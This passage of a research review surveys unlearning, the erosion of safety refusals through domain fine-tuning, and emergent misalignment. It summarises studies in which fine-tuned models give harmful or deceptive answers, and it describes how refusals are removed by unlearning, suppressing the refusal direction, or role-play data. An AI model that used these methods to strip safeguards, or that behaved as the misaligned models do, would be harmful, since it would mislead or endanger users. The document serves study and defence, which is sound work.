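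Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, reject that standard where invented answers could do harm, preferring a refusal, a minimal reply or even silence. Their method reduces the attention a model pays to the words that carry the unwanted facts. They have some stake in rejecting the standard, since their method did worse than two rivals on a common measure of similarity to a retrained model. The objection is still sound, because a retrained model's invented answers can do just as much harm.

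Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, make uncertainty the goal and don't train the model to refuse. Their method raises the entropy of the model's predictions on forgotten text only up to a limit:

L = the average of max(0, τ · log V − H), over all tokens of the forgotten text

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, log V is the highest possible entropy, and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and τ at 0.5, training would stop acting on a token once the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 179 tokens. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, which helps explain why it does so much damage elsewhere in the model.

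For the parent, an invented answer is the worst outcome. Gibberish and a stable refusal are both acceptable, but a refusal is more useful because it can point to a pharmacist. Someone worried about misuse would rank the outcomes differently. If the knowledge is gone, none of the three helps a poisoner. The least safe outcome is a polite refusal from a model that still has the knowledge. Developers who want both kinds of safety need to remove the knowledge first, then teach the refusal, and test each separately.

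### How easily the knowledge returns

Removed knowledge generally comes back more easily after unlearning than after filtering. Rathi and Radford compared the two by training each model further on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model unlearned with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than the token-removal model, 3 times fewer than the loss-masking model and 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model. It started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but most of that gap disappeared within a few training steps. As models grew, RMU's resistance to this retraining also declined faster than that of filtering.

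This suggests that RMU mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. Dang and colleagues concede that their own variants may also only block access. Gu and colleagues didn't study in depth whether ReVa's effects survive retraining, so the refusals in their table are evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, not of how it would behave after someone changed its weights.

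Whether a subject was filtered out of the training data or unlearned afterward also affects what happens if later training removes the refusal. A filtered model would probably go back to inventing medical answers, which are dangerous for a parent who relies on them but of little use to a poisoner, while an unlearned model might start giving correct ones.

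## What narrow fine-tuning does to a model's refusals and conduct

Most companies that want a specialist fine-tune a general model that has already had safety training, rather than filtering training data or unlearning knowledge. The fine-tuned model keeps most of its knowledge, so a tax specialist could still correctly answer a question about paracetamol, whether it came from a parent or a poisoner. But fine-tuning can weaken the model's tendency, learned in safety training, to refuse people who intend harm.

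The model's habit of refusing is vulnerable because training on the tax examples changes weights that affect when it refuses, but none of those examples call for a refusal. If refusals become rarer, the tax examples won't reveal the error. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) also cites evidence that safety training often acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Ordinary training data contains no refusals, unlike the data Yunis and colleagues used to teach models to reject off-topic requests, so every example trains the model to start with an answer.

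### Medical models and the models they came from

The clearest test compares a specialist model with the general model its developers started from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for two medical models in *JMedEthicBench*. They had language models write questions that violated 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. They turned these into conversations that start innocently and escalate. Two language models rated each response in 2,345 three-turn conversations on a scale from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

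Qwen3 scored 5.60 for safety with 8 billion parameters and 6.40 with 32 billion. II-Medical, a medical fine-tune of the same models, scored 4.50 and 4.85, so even the larger medical model was less safe than the smaller general one. But both pairs of models came from the same developer, so they can't show what medical fine-tuning does in general. Among all 22 models in the study, the median score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third, so a test with one question per conversation would miss much of the problem.

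*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. The medical models violated medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often on average, but only seven of the 14 were safer, and the average difference could easily be due to chance.

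The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion parameters and safer with 27 billion. UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both include fine-tunes of Llama 3, so medical training alone can't explain why their safety changed in opposite directions. The details of the training probably matter more. Many of the originals also had few refusals for fine-tuning to remove, since models in the Llama family gave violating responses to 81% of the instructions on average.

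In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested six science-specialized models with 3,000 requests about hazards such as explosives and controlled drugs. The specialists' answers broke the researchers' safety policy 59% to 92% of the time, compared with 11% to 88% for general models. BioMistral, a biology and medicine model, had the highest rate. This is good evidence that expertise doesn't make a model safe, but weaker evidence that specializing made these models less safe, because the researchers didn't compare the specialists with the models they were built from. The researchers suggest that further training eroded the safety of some specialists, while others never had enough safety training. They also selected requests that had drawn harmful answers from small general models, so high rates from specialists of similar size are unsurprising.

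### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on school math problems weakened the refusals of Maini and colleagues' models, and other harmless data can do the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, 2025) fine-tuned three models on harmless data, then asked them 5,000 harmful questions and another 5,000 that were disguised or altered to get around safety training. The table shows how often Llama-3 gave an unsafe answer.

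| Fine-tuning data | Plain harmful questions | Questions with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Medical answers | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical answers, rewritten as neat lists | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| The same lists, without role-play | 3.0% | 45.7% |
| Answers about Singapore's culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Culture answers in the medical set's format, without statements such as "as an AI" | 39.3% | 90.4% |
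| The same, with role-play | 64.2% | 96.4% |

The form of the answers mattered more than their content. Thousands of the original culture answers identified the model as an AI, which seems to have reinforced its safety training. Role-play gave the model a different identity and had the opposite effect. The last dataset contained only harmless facts about Singapore, so a developer who read it would have little reason to expect the model to give unsafe answers 64% of the time.

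The remedy worked better for some models than for others. After training on the medical answers, Mistral gave unsafe answers to 41% of plain questions, and rewriting them as lists reduced this only to 38%. The researchers left the system prompt empty, so an assistant with suitable instructions might give fewer unsafe answers.

Paramkusham found much smaller effects after fine-tuning three small models on health, law and finance. One, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests even before fine-tuning. For the other two, the share of requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase, from 1.5% to 11.8%, was for Gemma-2 2B after training on health.

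After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B's rate of failing to refuse rose from 8.5% to 10.2%. An earlier version of this study had reported a rise from 13% to 70% because the scoring program recognized only straight apostrophes and missed refusals in which the model wrote "can't" with a curly one.

Paramkusham also tried to preserve safety by mixing in general examples of preferred chatbot responses. Failures rose by a further 9.6 points on average, probably because most of these examples were helpful answers rather than refusals. When Gemma-2 2B was fine-tuned on finance data three times with only the random seed changed, it failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of the harmful requests. A company that tested one run and then retrained the model on the same data could therefore release a much less safe version.

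### Restoring refusals without retraining

If fine-tuning weakens refusals without erasing what produces them, developers may be able to strengthen them again. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried this on five medical, legal and financial models. From the original general model, they calculated a refusal direction r, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then changed some of the specialist's weights W:

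W′ = W + α · r · rᵀ · Π · W

Here α sets the strength of the change, and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the layer originally produced the output h, it now produces:

h′ = h + α · (rᵀ Π h) · r

The push toward refusal depends on the input. With α at 0.5, a harmful request with rᵀΠh = 4 gets a push of 2 along r, while a harmless one with rᵀΠh = 0.1 gets a push of only 0.05, so the developers don't need a separate program to identify harmful requests.

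The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after the change. The attack adds text that a program has optimized to overcome refusals.

| Specialist | Harmful requests in its field | General harmful requests with an attack | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
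| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.0% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training and no safety examples from the specialist model's field, although it did little for the Llama 2 finance model. Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker in the medical Llama 2 model, mostly because of changes in earlier layers. This supports the idea that fine-tuning weakens refusals without removing the mechanism behind them. But the method needed separate settings for each model, and anyone with the weights can also suppress the refusal direction.

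### Removing refusals on one subject

Some companies want fewer refusals. A security firm, for example, may need an assistant that helps staff test software for weaknesses. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to remove a model's refusals on one subject rather than its knowledge of that subject. They collected the model's own refusals, then trained the model to make those refusals less likely. The table shows the share of test requests each model refused.

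| Model | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral, safety refusals removed | 10% | 37% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen, original | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen, safety refusals removed | 13% | 18% | 62% | 71% |

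Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited side effects, while removing safety refusals affected almost every subject. The model's internal representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other subjects, whereas its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, so the exam would not have revealed these side effects.

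Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of refusals on other subjects while removing Mistral's safety refusals. This fully restored the model's cybersecurity refusals, but it still refused only 56.5% of the bias requests. They call the spread of lost refusals to other subjects emergent misalignment, a term researchers more often use for a model that produces harmful content when nobody has asked for it.

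### Insecure code and advice to commit crimes

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

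*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented the code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehavior largely disappeared. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

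That contrast doesn't appear in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Later experiments have mostly used bad medical, financial or sports advice, which produces misalignment more reliably.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

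One explanation is that the model infers from its training data what kind of character to play. An adviser who recklessly endangers patients would probably be reckless about money too, so training the model to give reckless medical advice may also make its financial advice reckless. Nadaf looked for such a persona in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the responses were the same, any differences in the model's activations had to come from the descriptions of the speaker. These differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated fields, including code.

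Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model without any fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the directions can cause broad misbehavior, at least in this one model. The intervention is less useful as a safety measure, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. The intervention may have kept the model from learning to behave badly at all, rather than keeping the bad behavior from generalizing beyond the training domain. It also had to take place during training, since removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misbehavior.

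Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that bad behavior spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data. The fine-tuned model's responses tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern.

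If this holds up, emergent misalignment is more predictable than its name suggests, because developers could estimate before training which questions it will affect. But the correlation would be a poor guide to any single question, because the researchers calculated it from averages of up to 20 prompts and reported it for the layer of each network where it was strongest.

They also found that changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions associated with misbehavior had a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice, where 1 means identical. Between the medical advice and insecure code models, the similarity was −0.04, or practically none.

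The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nadaf also found that fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice changed the model in similar ways, as Li and colleagues expect for these kinds of data. A shared reckless persona could explain how bad advice spreads from one field to another, while resemblance to the training data determines which prompts elicit it. This explanation fits insecure code less well, because insecure code shared the persona directions before fine-tuning, but training on it changed the models in a different way.

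A third possibility is that fine-tuning partly undoes safety training and lets behavior from pretraining return. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Questions that drew worse answers from one tended to draw worse answers from the other, but the correlation was only about 0.3 on their larger question sets. The loss of safety training may therefore contribute, but it can't explain why different bad datasets produce different misbehavior.

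### Bad data from several fields

If the model is inferring a character from its data, bad examples from several fields should be stronger evidence of that character than the same amount from one. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields. Training on the mixture made a set of harmful answers to unrelated questions more probable than combining the weight changes from four separately trained models did. A four-field mixture of harmless data had a smaller effect, so variety alone doesn't explain the increase.

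The evidence from the models' actual answers is weaker. About 26.9% were misaligned after training on bad examples from four fields, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, and that gap could be due to chance. A mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. The comparison with the combined weight changes also reversed when Nadaf accounted for good answers becoming more probable too. This evidence is too weak to conclude that a company can limit the damage from bad examples by keeping them within one field. The difference between bad and harmless data is much clearer, since the harmless four-field mixture produced only 1.0% misaligned answers.

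### How much the rates depend on the test

Most of these rates come from a language model that scores each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a different judge or threshold can substantially change the rate for identical answers. A fine-tuned model may also score badly because it has become less capable, since an answer can be wrong through confusion as well as malice.

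They built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each kind, they left out items from the field of the fine-tuning data and calculated:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deception from 50% to 75% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. The researchers applied this test to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 bad datasets.

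The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The smaller shifts in Gemma and Qwen, the two newest models, are encouraging, with two caveats. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have changed too little of it to have much effect. Gemma 4 still had a shift of 0.425 for deception. Ministral's high figure may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on general tests fell by 6.7 percentage points.

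The broader test also caught changes that the original eight questions missed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but caused a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A company that used only the eight questions could wrongly conclude that its fine-tuning had done no harm.

### What an ordinary company should expect

A tax firm that fine-tunes a model on accurate, careful answers mainly risks weakening its refusals. The model may be more likely to tell someone who asks what dose would be fatal, especially after several attempts, but it is unlikely to advise an ordinary customer to commit a crime unprompted. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the prompts from 12 of their bad datasets, and misbehavior outside the field hardly changed.

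Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on user-posted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misbehavior, though the lowest-rated caused more. High user ratings therefore don't guarantee that answers are safe to train on.

Emergent misalignment is more likely if the firm's archive contains reckless or deliberately misleading advice. For example, old replies that recommended hiding income would resemble the risky financial advice that researchers use to produce the effect. They would also use the question-and-advice format, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* links to stronger effects than code.

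A weaker refusal could even help the parent asking about paracetamol, provided the model still gives the right dose. Fine-tuning can raise or lower its accuracy. Paramkusham tested models on questions that often draw fluent but false answers, and found that finance training lowered Gemma-2 2B's score from 0.53 to 0.48 but raised Llama 3.2 1B's from 0.43 to 0.46.
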